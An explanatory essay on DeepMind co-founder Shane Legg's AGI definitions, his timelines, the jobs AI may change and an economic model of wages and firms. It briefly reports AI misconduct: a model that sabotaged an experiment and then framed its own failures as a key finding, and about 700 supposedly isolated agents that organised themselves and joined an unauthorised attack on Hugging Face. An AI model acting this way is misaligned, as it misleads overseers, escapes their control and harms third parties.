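# Shane Legg on how AGI could change work, wealth and institutions

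## Who is Shane Legg, and what does he mean by AGI?

Shane Legg is a computer scientist who grew up in New Zealand and co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. Google later bought the company, now called Google DeepMind, where Legg is Chief AGI Scientist. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the breadth of human cognitive ability. Legg helped coin the term. The researcher Ben Goertzel wanted a name for machines that could do many things, at a time when most AI programs did one, and Legg suggested including the word "general". Legg told this story in December 2025 on DeepMind's podcast, hosted by the mathematician Hannah Fry. StationLM's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025) is a machine-made transcript of the episode. Some years after Legg's proposal, he and Goertzel learned that Mark Gubrud had already used the term in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology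 and security.

Legg told Fry that his main focus now is what happens to everything else if AGI arrives and is reasonably safe. Since September 2026 he has also been a director and the managing editor of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

### From building AGI to its consequences

Legg's public statements before 2025 are mostly about whether AGI is possible, how to recognise it and when it will come. In excerpts from "The road to AGI", a DeepMind podcast episode released on 15 February 2022, which a forum user posted as *DeepMind* (2022), Legg recalls that ten or twelve years earlier AGI had been "lunatic fringe" and researchers would roll their eyes and walk away. He puts the odds of AGI by about 2030 at 50-50.

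Two interviews followed in 2023. According to TED's description, *The transformative potential of AGI* (Legg and Anderson, 2023), the October conversation, covers how AGI has developed, how to make it safe and ethical, and what kind of world it might bring. The consequences of AGI hardly figure in the other interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel divides it into seven parts, on subjects such as measurement, new architectures, alignment and timelines, and none is about work or wealth. When Patel asked whether the years up to 2028 would bring trillions of dollars of economic impact and a world gone crazy, Legg replied that models would become more factual and multimodal, and that there would be "loads of great applications".

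The conversation with Fry, published on 11 December 2025, focuses more on social questions. In DeepMind's description, which Video Highlight's *The arrival of AGI* reproduces, three of the five subjects after the introduction are social: economic transformation, the future of work and human flourishing.

Interviewers choose the questions, so the time an interview spends on a topic is weak evidence that Legg has changed his mind. His own description of his focus is better evidence, and so is the work he has taken on since, which includes the institute and an economics paper on wages and companies that he co-wrote in October 2026. His attention seems to have shifted more than his beliefs, since he had already told Patel in 2023 that human-level AI would be "economically transformative". He hasn't dropped the technical questions either. He is the last of fourteen authors on *From AGI to ASI*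 (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which is largely about how AI might develop after it reaches human level.

### Three levels

Legg's definitions go back to his academic work with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In 2007 they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments", and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) takes this definition as its starting point. The formal version averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, giving simpler tasks more weight. But as Legg explained to Patel, a task's simplicity depends on the abstract computer used to describe it, and no choice of computer is uniquely right. His solution was to take human intelligence, in the kind of world humans live in, as the natural reference point.

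He now distinguishes three levels:

- **Minimal AGI** is an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive things people can typically do.
- **Full AGI** covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional feats such as a new theory in physics or a great symphony.
- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI)** has the generality of AGI but is somehow far beyond what humans can reach. Legg told Fry that he had tried several times to define it properly and that every attempt had significant problems.

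Legg said he sets the first bar where he does because a lower one would let an AI qualify while failing at things we expect of almost anyone, and a higher one would exclude many people, even though we consider them generally intelligent.

Legg's proposed test for minimal AGI has two stages. The AI first attempts a large collection of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which the testers know typical human performance, and a single failure disqualifies it. If it passes, a team spends a month or more looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI cannot, and they may look inside the system. If they find none, Legg would accept that minimal AGI has arrived for most practical purposes. An AI could pass without being exceptional at anything, as long as the testers found no gaps in its abilities, and this matters for his economic views.

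Documents that Legg has signed with others use somewhat different wording. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, which allows for a few gaps. In the launch essay of the DeepMind Institute, Legg and his fellow directors Demis Hassabis and James Manyika define it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, which sounds closer to full AGI. Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence more concretely than Legg did with Fry, as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because, with later technology, the experts could in principle build a superintelligence first and hand it the problem.

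### Why the definition leaves out the economy

Other people define AGI by what it would do to the economy. Legg's explanation is that many who heard the term early on pictured something decades away that would transform society, so they made that transformation part of the definition. He thinks of AGI as the point in history when machines belong in a similar category to human minds.

Fry asked him about one economic test, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Legg objected that a lot of people would struggle to do that, while a trading algorithm might manage it and be able to do nothing else. He also thinks much of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from people defining it differently. When someone tells him AGI is fifteen or twenty years away, he sometimes finds that they expect the same events as he does but use the word differently.

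By Legg's definition, minimal AGI need not transform the economy by itself because, as he points out, the typical person is no Mozart or Einstein. An AI that writes professional software could also change how software companies hire, even if it falls short of minimal AGI because it cannot reliably count the lines meeting at a point in a diagram, one of the weaknesses Legg described in 2025.

Minimal AGI could still have large effects. In 2023 Legg told Patel that human-level AI would be transformative because machines could then do the cognitive tasks that people do in the economy. Genewein and colleagues note another difference between an AI of typical ability and a typical person, which is that operators can copy a digital system with everything it has learned, start as many copies as they need and stop them again. The researchers also say the first AGI will already be superhuman at many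 tasks, because current models are. The size of the effects will depend on things the definition leaves open, such as what a copy costs to run.

### The forecast

In December 2025 Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%. He guessed it would take about two years, but said it could take one or five. He expected full AGI to follow three to six years later, as The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* also reported, and in any case within a decade. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, the three-to-six-year estimate would put full AGI between 2031 and 2034.

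Legg told Patel that he formed this forecast around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil persuaded him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. Legg reasoned that this growth would make scalable algorithms more and more valuable, so researchers would probably find them. He also expected that in the 2020s researchers could train models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. In a 2011 blog post he expressed the forecast as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates, with a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025. Such a curve puts somewhat more than half of the probability before its mean, so "50% by 2028" is an approximation.

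Legg's consistency is unusual, and his reasoning about data and computing power has held up well. But the forecast is still unresolved, and because he gave it even odds, this single outcome will be weak evidence of his skill as a forecaster either way. Legg joked to Patel that in 2029 someone would tell him he had been wrong, when he had only given it a 50% chance.

Others think AGI is already here. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. According to Constantin, Legg told the Financial Times that month that it was premature to declare AGI achieved. TVBS's *DeepMind共同創辦人警告AI發展不能超越安全 籲審慎看待AGI* reports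 that in the same interview he kept his 50% estimate for 2028 and did not think GPT-6 Astra could do most economically valuable cognitive work.

That last standard is economic, and Legg seems to have been holding OpenAI to its own definition. His own definition is harder to satisfy with high benchmark scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an agent must work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. Such a score is strong evidence of flexibility, but under Legg's test, one ordinary task the model could not do would outweigh that score. He and his fellow directors wrote in the same month that current systems still fail at some basic tasks.

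### Why he expects AI to pass human level

Legg does not expect progress to stop at full AGI. He argued this to Fry by comparing the brain with a data centre as physical objects. The last column below shows the ratios, calculated from his figures.

| | Human brain | Data centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | about 20 watts | 200 megawatts | 10 million |
| Signal frequency | about 100 hertz, perhaps 200 | 10 billion hertz | 50 to 100 million |
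| Signal speed | about 30 metres a second | 300 million metres a second (the speed of light) | 10 million |
| Weight | a few pounds | several million pounds | roughly 1 million |

Legg summed this up as six, seven or perhaps eight orders of magnitude on all four measures at once. He expects machines to surpass people in cognition, just as cranes lift more than people do and the Hubble telescope sees further.

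None of these ratios measures intelligence. Power is an input, and a brain that runs on 20 watts is very efficient. The 200 megawatts also power a whole building, which may be running many copies of a model for different users. The data centre's advantage in signal speed shrinks when distance is taken into account. A signal at 30 metres a second crosses a brain 15 centimetres wide in 5 milliseconds, while light crosses a data centre 300 metres long in one microsecond, so the data centre is about 5,000 times faster from end to end, rather than 10 million. The comparison also leaves out how many signals travel at the same time, and the brain's connections work in parallel on an enormous scale.

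Even a ten-million-fold advantage in computation might produce a much smaller advantage in ability. Genewein and colleagues describe two extremes. Capabilities might grow in proportion to effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), or each further step in capability might require multiplying the compute again. If each step took ten times more, ten million times more compute would give seven steps. They think the truth could lie anywhere in between. There are also hard limits, including one on how much any system can learn from a given amount of data. Legg himself said that computational complexity might keep a superintelligence from being much better than humans at certain things.

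The physical comparison supports the more modest claim that the human brain is not an upper limit on intelligence, since the brain had to fit into a skull and run on food. Genewein and colleagues similarly think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts large groups of AIs working together. They leave how far beyond that level AI would go, and how fast, as open research questions.

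### "Reasonably safe"

All of Legg's social forecasts assume that AGI arrives and is "reasonably safe for its level of capability". He makes this assumption so that he can address the other questions, and he has not claimed that it will prove true. In April 2025 he co-wrote a 145-page DeepMind paper on safety, which said that AGI could pose a risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) noted that the paper did not specify how AGI might lead to human extinction.

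"Reasonably" allows for some failures. Legg told Fry that complete reliability is impossible, as it is in surgery, and that developers have to weigh benefits against risks. He thinks they should test models before release, for example to see whether they will help with bioweapons or hacking, then monitor them in use and withdraw them if the failures are unacceptable. He is especially hopeful about having a model reason step by step about the ethics of an action before taking it, while people check that the visible reasoning actually drives the model's behaviour. When Patel pressed him in 2023, Legg conceded that getting a model to hold the right values in the first place is "the challenge".

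By September 2026 Legg was warning that capabilities must not outpace safety controls. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the rival laboratory Anthropic, had proposed slowing the release of frontier models without pausing it, and Constantin reports that Legg called the proposal "worth considering". Legg's 50% estimate for 2028 covers only the arrival of minimal AGI, so the chance that it arrives by then and is also reasonably safe is at most 50%.

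## Which jobs does Legg expect AI to change first?

Legg expects AI to change software engineering and other purely cognitive work first, but he does not expect the largest upheavals in the next few years. When Fry asked him in December 2025 what was coming, he said that AI systems would go from being useful tools to doing more of the economically valuable work. He thought this would happen faster in some fields than in others and would disrupt the labour market "in certain areas", according to StationLM. But he has told the heads of leading British universities that in ten years AGI will have arrived and will start to be able to do a significant fraction of all kinds of cognitive work.

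Legg expects the change to be uneven because AI's abilities are uneven. He said that AI systems were not yet good at continual learning, which matters especially for employment because new employees learn the job over time.

### The laptop rule

Legg gave Fry a rule of thumb for which jobs are exposed to AI. If someone can do a job entirely over the internet, using only a laptop's keyboard, screen, camera, speaker and microphone, it is probably cognitive work. He thinks advanced AI will be able to do such work "to some extent". The worker and employer exchange only text, sound, images or keystrokes, and software can send and receive all of these without a body.

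High pay doesn't protect a job from AI. Legg pointed out that much of the best-paid work is elite cognitive work, such as handling complex international mergers, advanced finance and software engineering. High pay could even make the change come sooner, since an employer saves more by automating a highly paid job than a low-paid one. But the rule only identifies jobs that AI could enter, not how much of each job it can do. For example, a merger lawyer also takes responsibility for advice and keeps clients' trust, but because much of that happens over a laptop too, the whole job counts as exposed under the rule.

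Legg thinks physical work will be relatively protected in the short to medium term, even if AI's cognitive abilities advance quickly. He doubts that robots will be able to do a plumber's work in that period, and he expects them to take quite a while after that to compete with human plumbers on price.

He also thinks some laptop work will keep its value because a particular person does it. His example was an influencer, whose audience knows a real person with a certain personality is behind the work. This protection depends on what customers want, and Legg said only that it "may be valuable in many cases". When Fry remarked that this left a lot of people, Legg did not dispute it.

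### From 100 engineers to 20

In Legg's one numerical example, a company that used to need 100 software engineers may in a few years need 20, who use advanced AI tools. He did not say what would happen to the other 80. Fry described them as no longer needed, and mentioned graduates in entry-level jobs as the first people to feel the effects.

If 20 engineers can produce what 100 did before, each produces five times as much. The number of jobs then depends on how much software people want, and Legg gave no figure for that. The cases in this table are illustrations that Legg did not claim himself.

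| Demand for software | Engineers needed | Jobs lost out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 20 | 80 |
| Doubles | 40 | 60 |
| Grows fivefold | 100 | 0 |

Demand would probably grow, because software would become cheaper. Suppose engineers' pay were the only cost and companies passed all the savings on to customers. The price would fall by 80%, and customers would have to buy five times as much software, spending the same total as they do now, to keep all 100 engineers in work. In practice the AI tools also cost money, so the price would fall by less and some of the spending would go to AI companies.

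The speed of the change matters too. If a tenth of the engineers left each year and the company replaced none, it would still have 66 after four years. To get down to 20 in that time, it would have to lay people off or lose them much faster. A company that wants fewer engineers would probably stop hiring first, which would hurt people looking for their first job.

### How much paid work can AI do?

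*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing the laptop rule directly. The benchmark uses 240 freelance projects that human professionals had completed, in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human evaluators compare the two results. The agent's score is the percentage of projects on which its work is at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it.

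In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which notes that the newer models also had better supporting software. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private for scoring, so the best agent went from completing about 6 of them to about 95 in thirteen months. This strongly supports Legg's expectation that AI would take on more valuable work, although the best agent still fails on most projects.

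The index leaves out laptop work that involves dealing with other people. It also leaves out back-end software development, because evaluators could not easily judge it on a web platform. Software, research and writing, which models do relatively well, make up a smaller share of the index than of earlier benchmarks. The index may therefore understate AI's progress in software, the field Legg singled out.

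Results on $200 projects are also weak evidence about elite work. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) try to test such work more directly in *GDPx*, with a benchmark covering eleven fields, including law, finance and software engineering. As of early November, the best model scored 12%. They designed the benchmark to challenge the strongest models, so the low score does not show that AI fails at most of what lawyers and bankers do in an ordinary week.

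Freelance briefs are self-contained, while employees often have to work out for themselves what a task requires. The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The October 2026 test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees, and that Epoch would need a model to meet all of them before handing over a task.

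Some of the errors were serious. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the limit on how much text a model could produce so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

Epoch tested newer models in November. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. But Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

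Epoch's choice of tasks makes total failure more likely, because dropping tasks that AI has mastered removes its successes from the results. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

These tests fit Legg's picture of a smaller team with powerful tools. As long as any piece of AI work may contain a serious mistake, a company needs people who can recognise one, but it needs fewer of them each time AI becomes reliable at another task.

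### What has happened to hiring?

Employment figures are harder to interpret because many things besides AI affect them. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. According to the report, the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, whereas the 2005–2019 trend would have given 33.4 million, leaving 1.5 million "missing".

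White-collar employment has actually fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 jobs in that gap would exist only if the old trend had continued, so the size of the gap depends heavily on that assumption. The researchers say companies never hired the missing workers, rather than laying them off. They name AI as only one possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

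The timing also suggests that AI is not the whole explanation. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates the start of the job losses in finance, information and professional services to late 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT around that time, so AI can hardly have caused the first losses, though it may have added to later ones.

The figures on entry-level jobs point more directly to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed. Some employers may also be redefining these jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization.'*, reports that the consultancy PwC found employers now ask for more in entry-level roles, which puts these roles out of reach of many beginners.

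Edlich and Slok (2026), however, found no detectable change in employment after 2023 in the occupations most exposed to AI, although wage growth in them was weaker. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* used records of how people use Claude to identify these occupations, then compared them with less exposed ones among 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. The data end before most of the rise in Remote Labor Index scores, so they may have missed more recent effects.

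It is too early to test Legg's 100-to-20 example, because he allowed a few years for it and only one has passed. The white-collar total also covers far more than software.

The evidence on pay does not show that the best-paid workers will suffer first. In Edlich and Slok's data, the weaker wage growth was concentrated among the lowest earners. In the McKinsey consultancy's forecast *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that more than 70% of the employment in shrinking occupations could be in the lowest-paid 40% of jobs. They expect job losses mainly in office support, retail and sales, and transport.

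McKinsey's forecast covers every kind of automation, which helps explain why it includes transport. Office support is largely laptop work, so its decline would fit Legg's rule. So would the growth that Ramírez and colleagues expect in healthcare and construction, where much of the work is physical. They also expect management jobs to grow, though much of that work needs only a laptop. AI may greatly change a well-paid job without reducing the number of people who do it.

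### Narayanan's view

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) draws on the history of technologies such as electricity. The economic effects of discovering the principles of electromagnetism depended on what people then built and how widely they used it. He thinks the same is true of AI, and that capability is only one of the factors that decide whether an organisation can use it for real work.

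Narayanan and Legg largely agree about the next few years. Both expect people to work with AI rather than disappear from the workplace, and both see software as one of the first fields to change. Both also compare AI's importance to that of the Industrial Revolution. Narayanan expects the jobs of the future to be "radically different". Legg can also accept the point about milestones, since he doesn't think minimal AGI would necessarily revolutionise the world.

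Legg and Narayanan disagree about where the change leads. Narayanan sees AI as a technology that amplifies what people can do, so he thinks this is the best time to build taste, judgement and skills that complement it. He warns that people who expect AI to replace them and rush to make money instead may waste the best years for learning. Legg expects machines to go well beyond human cognition, and he thinks the system in which people earn a living through their labour may stop working as it does now. Narayanan allows for one exception, that AI might begin to improve itself and break with past patterns. He takes this possibility seriously but says he isn't very worried about it.

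The disagreement is about whether people will still add something to cognitive work once AI can do each of its tasks. Epoch's results fit Narayanan's view for now, because people still have to judge and correct what the models produce, but the rise in the Remote Labor Index shows how quickly people's share of the work could shrink. If AI passed tests like Epoch's on nearly every task and companies kept hiring people for laptop jobs, that would be good evidence for Narayanan's view. If companies stopped hiring, the technology's slow spread would only have delayed the replacement of workers.

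## How could wages and companies change as AI improves?

Legg and two Google DeepMind economists, Alex Imas and Andrew Koh, have built a mathematical model of when companies would still pay people for work that AI can also do. They present it in *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 31 October 2026). Imas, who directs Google DeepMind's research on the economics of AGI, and Koh are the lead authors, so the paper is not simply a statement of Legg's own views. The three call their results scenarios that follow from assumptions, not forecasts. Imas said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that individual economists' forecasts are "not necessarily very useful".

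### Why the economy has changed so little

Imas and colleagues begin by asking why employment and the structure of markets have hardly changed, even though leading models matched or beat experienced professionals on 48% to 71% of tasks in an OpenAI test covering 44 occupations. They point out that such tests compare one AI with one person, while in the economy companies compete, and each can combine people who are good at different things. Copies of a single AI model all have the same weaknesses, so adding copies increases output without making up for those weaknesses.

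The companion essay, *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026), supports this with data on people. According to a Chinese news report by 新智元, *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), the researchers tested 100 people in six areas, including mathematics, science and culture. A person's score in one area hardly predicted their score in another. Pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs.

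### Fourteen workers

In the paper's main example, six coders, six writers and two coordinators make up an economy whose product requires both code and writing. Coders have a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, writers have the reverse, and coordinators have a skill of 1 at both.

A firm's **competence** is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills, which is 2 ÷ (1/coding + 1/writing). This average stays close to the lower number, which reflects the fact that good code is worth little if nobody can follow the documentation. A coder with a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, working alone, has a competence of 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill, so its competence is 5.

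Random pairs of these twelve specialists would have an average competence of about 3.5, since some pairs would be two coders or two writers. Complementary pairs would therefore do about 41% better than random ones. This is close to the 32% in the essay's test, so the invented skills are less extreme than they look.

**Coordination** is the ability to work well with others. It is 0.75 for coders and writers and 0.97 for coordinators. In a firm with *m* workers and average coordination *c*, each worker produces:

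competence × e^(1.75*m*/(1+*m*)) × (1+*m*)^(*c*−1)

The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly and then levels off. The last term is the cost of keeping more people informed and pulling in the same direction. As long as *c* is below 1, this cost eventually outweighs the gain. Setting the derivative to zero gives the size at which output per worker peaks:

*m** = 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1

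| Average coordination | Best firm size |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.78 | about 7 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 |
| 0.96 | about 43 |
| 0.99 | 174 |

Competence does not appear in this formula, so a more competent firm has the same best size, though it produces more at every size. If coordination is above 1, a firm has no best size, because every additional worker makes the others more productive. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why one giant firm doesn't employ everyone. In this model, it's because human coordination is below 1.

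All prices and pay are measured in units of the cost of running one AI copy. Before AI arrives, the workers sell to a "deep" market, one so large that buyers will take any amount at a price of 0.30. Anyone who leaves production gets 0.25, the "outside wage". Six coders in a firm of their own earn 1.49 each. When writers join them in mixed teams, everyone earns 4.13, although the coders are no better at coding. Adding a coordinator to each team raises specialists' pay to 4.15. The coordinators earn 2.41, compared with 0.70 working alone.

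### Four kinds of AI

Imas and colleagues then add an AI that firms can copy as often as they like. They classify it by whether its skill is above 9, which here means it is better than every person at both tasks, and whether its coordination is above 1. *Supercompetent* AI passes only the skill threshold, *supercooperative* AI passes only the coordination threshold, and superintelligence (ASI) passes both. *Minimal AGI* passes neither but at least matches the average person working alone. The table shows one worked case of each.

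| | No AI | Minimal AGI | Supercompetent | Supercooperative | ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI skill at each task | – | 1.69 | 12 | 1.69 | 12 |
| AI coordination | – | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.60 | 1.05 |
| Specialist pay | 4.15 | 2.90 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Coordinator pay | 2.41 | 1.30 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Specialists in work (of 12) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Coordinators in work (of 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | about 1 | 0 |

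This "minimal AGI" differs slightly from the one Legg described to Fry. His test allows no gaps in ability, while the model averages over two tasks. His definition also leaves out how well copies of the AI work together. The general version of the model instead defines minimal AGI as an AI whose mix of abilities matches the average of some team of people that could exist.

With **minimal AGI**, all fourteen people keep their jobs, but their pay falls. A firm of about seven AI copies can make the product for 0.20 a unit, and because anyone can start such a firm, competition brings the price down from 0.30 to 0.20. Human teams are still more productive than AI teams, but people's skills are no longer scarce, so specialists' pay depends on what it would cost to replace them with copies. A coder and a writer who join an AI firm together have an average skill of 5, compared with 1.69 for the copies.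 Each is therefore worth 5 ÷ 1.69 = 2.97 copies, or 2.90 after adjusting for the fact that they coordinate slightly less well than the AI.

**Supercompetent AI.** The coordinators, who would come last in any individual test, are now the best paid. They work in AI firms, where a coordinator's own coding and writing are worth 0.08 of a copy. Making the AI copies work together better adds 0.39, which brings a coordinator's pay to 0.48. The specialists can no longer earn as much in the deep market, so they move to a small niche market, where the price falls to zero if firms supply 200 units.

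In the **supercooperative AI** scenario, one giant AI firm takes over the deep market because its cost per unit keeps falling as it grows. Its AI is no more skilled than minimal AGI. The niche market is too small for a firm of that size, so human teams survive there and all twelve specialists stay employed. About one of the two coordinators becomes unemployed because the AI now coordinates better than people do.

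In the **ASI** scenario, a giant AI firm again supplies the deep market, and both coordinators are out of work. The specialists still make 165 of the niche market's 187 units, although the AI is better than they are at everything. Firms hire them because a specialist costs 0.27 and an AI copy costs 1. But 0.27 is barely above the outside wage, so even a modest further improvement in AI could end these jobs. Imas and colleagues say they describe only the threshold of ASI, which is far short of the superintelligence Legg has in mind.

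### Does lower pay make people poorer?

The 30% fall in experts' wages predicted in 新智元's headline is the fall from 4.15 to 2.90, measured relative to the cost of computing. But the product becomes cheaper too, so a specialist's pay buys slightly more of it under minimal AGI, 14.4 units compared with 4.15 ÷ 0.30 = 13.8 before AI. A coordinator's pay buys less, falling from 8.0 units to 6.4.

The difference is even larger with supercompetent AI, when the price in the deep market is about 0.028. Specialists' pay has fallen by more than 90% relative to computing, but they can still buy 13.9 units, about as much as before AI. Coordinators can buy 16.8 units, twice as much as before. How real workers would fare depends on how much they spend on things that AI makes cheaper. Someone who spends most of their pay on rent would feel much more of the pay cut.

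In another of the paper's examples, coordinators' pay first rises and then falls as AI improves. It rises at first because better AI makes firms grow, and large firms need more coordination. If the firms had kept their original size and mix of workers, coordinators' pay would have fallen throughout.

### Gradual and sudden job losses

Specialists keep their jobs in all four cases partly because they will work for as little as 0.25. To study unemployment, Imas and colleagues raise the outside wage to 1, the same as the cost of an AI copy. They then improve the AI in two ways.

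In one scenario, AI coordination stays at 0.96 while skill rises from 3 to 3.4. Human-only firms disappear before the scenario starts, and people work alongside AI in a mixed firm. The firm needs slightly fewer people with each improvement, so the number of employed specialists falls smoothly from 4.58 (the model allows fractions of a worker) to zero at a skill of about 3.30.

In the other, AI skill stays at 4 and coordination rises from 0.80. All twelve specialists have jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, when they all lose them at once. By then they work in human-only firms of six, where each person produces 13.8 units. AI firms are less competent, at 4 instead of 5, but at a coordination of 0.85 their best size is almost eleven copies, and each copy also produces 13.8 units. Any further improvement makes AI firms cheaper, so no human-only firm can cover its costs.

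An improvement too small to show up in a benchmark could therefore remove a whole group of jobs, while a much larger one might have little effect in an economy far from the threshold. But the result depends heavily on the outside wage. If that wage were still 0.25, an AI with a skill of 4 could not displace the specialists at any coordination below 1. Even with coordination just below 1, AI firms would lose money if they charged less than 0.043 a unit, and at that price specialists could still earn about 0.60 each.

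The outcome depends on the outside wage relative to the price of computing, and the model holds that price fixed. Making computing 75% cheaper would have the same effect as raising the outside wage from 0.25 to 1. If demand for AI outgrew the supply of chips and electricity, running a copy would cost more and people's jobs would be safer. The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) reaches a related conclusion in *We Won't be Missed*, finding that wages in an economy with AGI converge in the long run to the opportunity cost of computing resources.

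### How well do AI agents work together now?

If the model is right, it is important to measure how well AI agents coordinate, but few benchmarks do. The evidence in the paper suggests that agents still coordinate poorly. Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that adding agents made performance 39% to 70% worse on planning tasks in which each step depends on the last. Cemri and colleagues found the same year that teams of agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, as agents lost information in handovers or worked towards different goals.

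Toby Ord's 2026 experiments provide the most useful figure because it corresponds directly to coordination in the model. His results imply a value between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the number of agents raises output by 39% to 60%. The range is well below 1, the value at which doubling the agents would double output. It is also below the 0.75 for human specialists, but Imas and colleagues chose that number for their example and did not measure it. They note that Ord's figure leaves out speed, which is a major reason to use many agents.

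One case that Imas and colleagues cite could support the opposite view. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated set up a message board, and about 700 of them joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Imas and colleagues count this as a breakdown because the agents were not doing their assigned tasks. But hundreds of agents organised themselves without help, so the obstacle here may have been controlling the agents more than their ability to organise.

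Companies also struggle to combine the work of people who use AI. Executives have told the business professor Ethan Mollick that a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive, while their companies as a whole have seen no similar gains. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) blames this largely on AI products designed for one person at a time. These are anecdotes, but they fit the paper's view that individual ability does not add up automatically. They also suggest that better products could partly solve the problem before AI agents learn to cooperate.

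### Will pay change before employment?

Imas wrote in November that AI's effects will probably appear in wages before they appear in employment or the structure of markets. Edlich and Slok found weaker wage growth in exposed occupations but no detectable change in employment, which fits this prediction. The studies of beginners that Imas and colleagues cite fit it less well, because junior employment in exposed occupations fell by 7.7% to 19%, while starting wages fell by only 4.2%.

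Wages move first in the model partly because its labour market adjusts instantly. Pay drops until everyone who wants a job at the new rate has one. Real employers often find it easier to stop hiring than to cut pay, and people who lose a job need time to find another. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic Institute model released a month before the DeepMind paper, includes this job search. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In the mildest, unemployment rises by a tenth of a percentage point.

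Data on companies are also mixed. Startups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than other startups of the same age, as the model implies for a period when AI is bad at coordination. But managers make up a smaller share of staff at the AI startups, which does not fit well with the idea that coordinators become more valuable.

### Which assumptions matter most?

The assumption that most protects specialists' pay is that there is only one type of AI. Suppose firms could rent two models, one with a coder's skills and one with a writer's, both with a coordination of 0.78. Each would have a competence of 1.8 on its own, barely above minimal AGI's 1.69. Together they would reach 5, just as the human teams do, and specialists' pay would fall to about 0.94 instead of 2.90. Companies can already use different models for different jobs. In another DeepMind Institute essay, *Artificial symbiotic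 intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI may arrive as a society of agents that can do more together than any single model.

The formula for output affects the numbers more than the general argument. Imas and colleagues call it "a little 'ad hoc'". If the gain from dividing up work were 1 instead of 1.75, the best size for a firm of specialists would be three people, not six. The threshold at 1 does not depend on this choice of formula, and they prove it for a broad class of formulas. But the proof applies to markets that grow without limit. In a market of ordinary size, the shift to giant firms could be more gradual.

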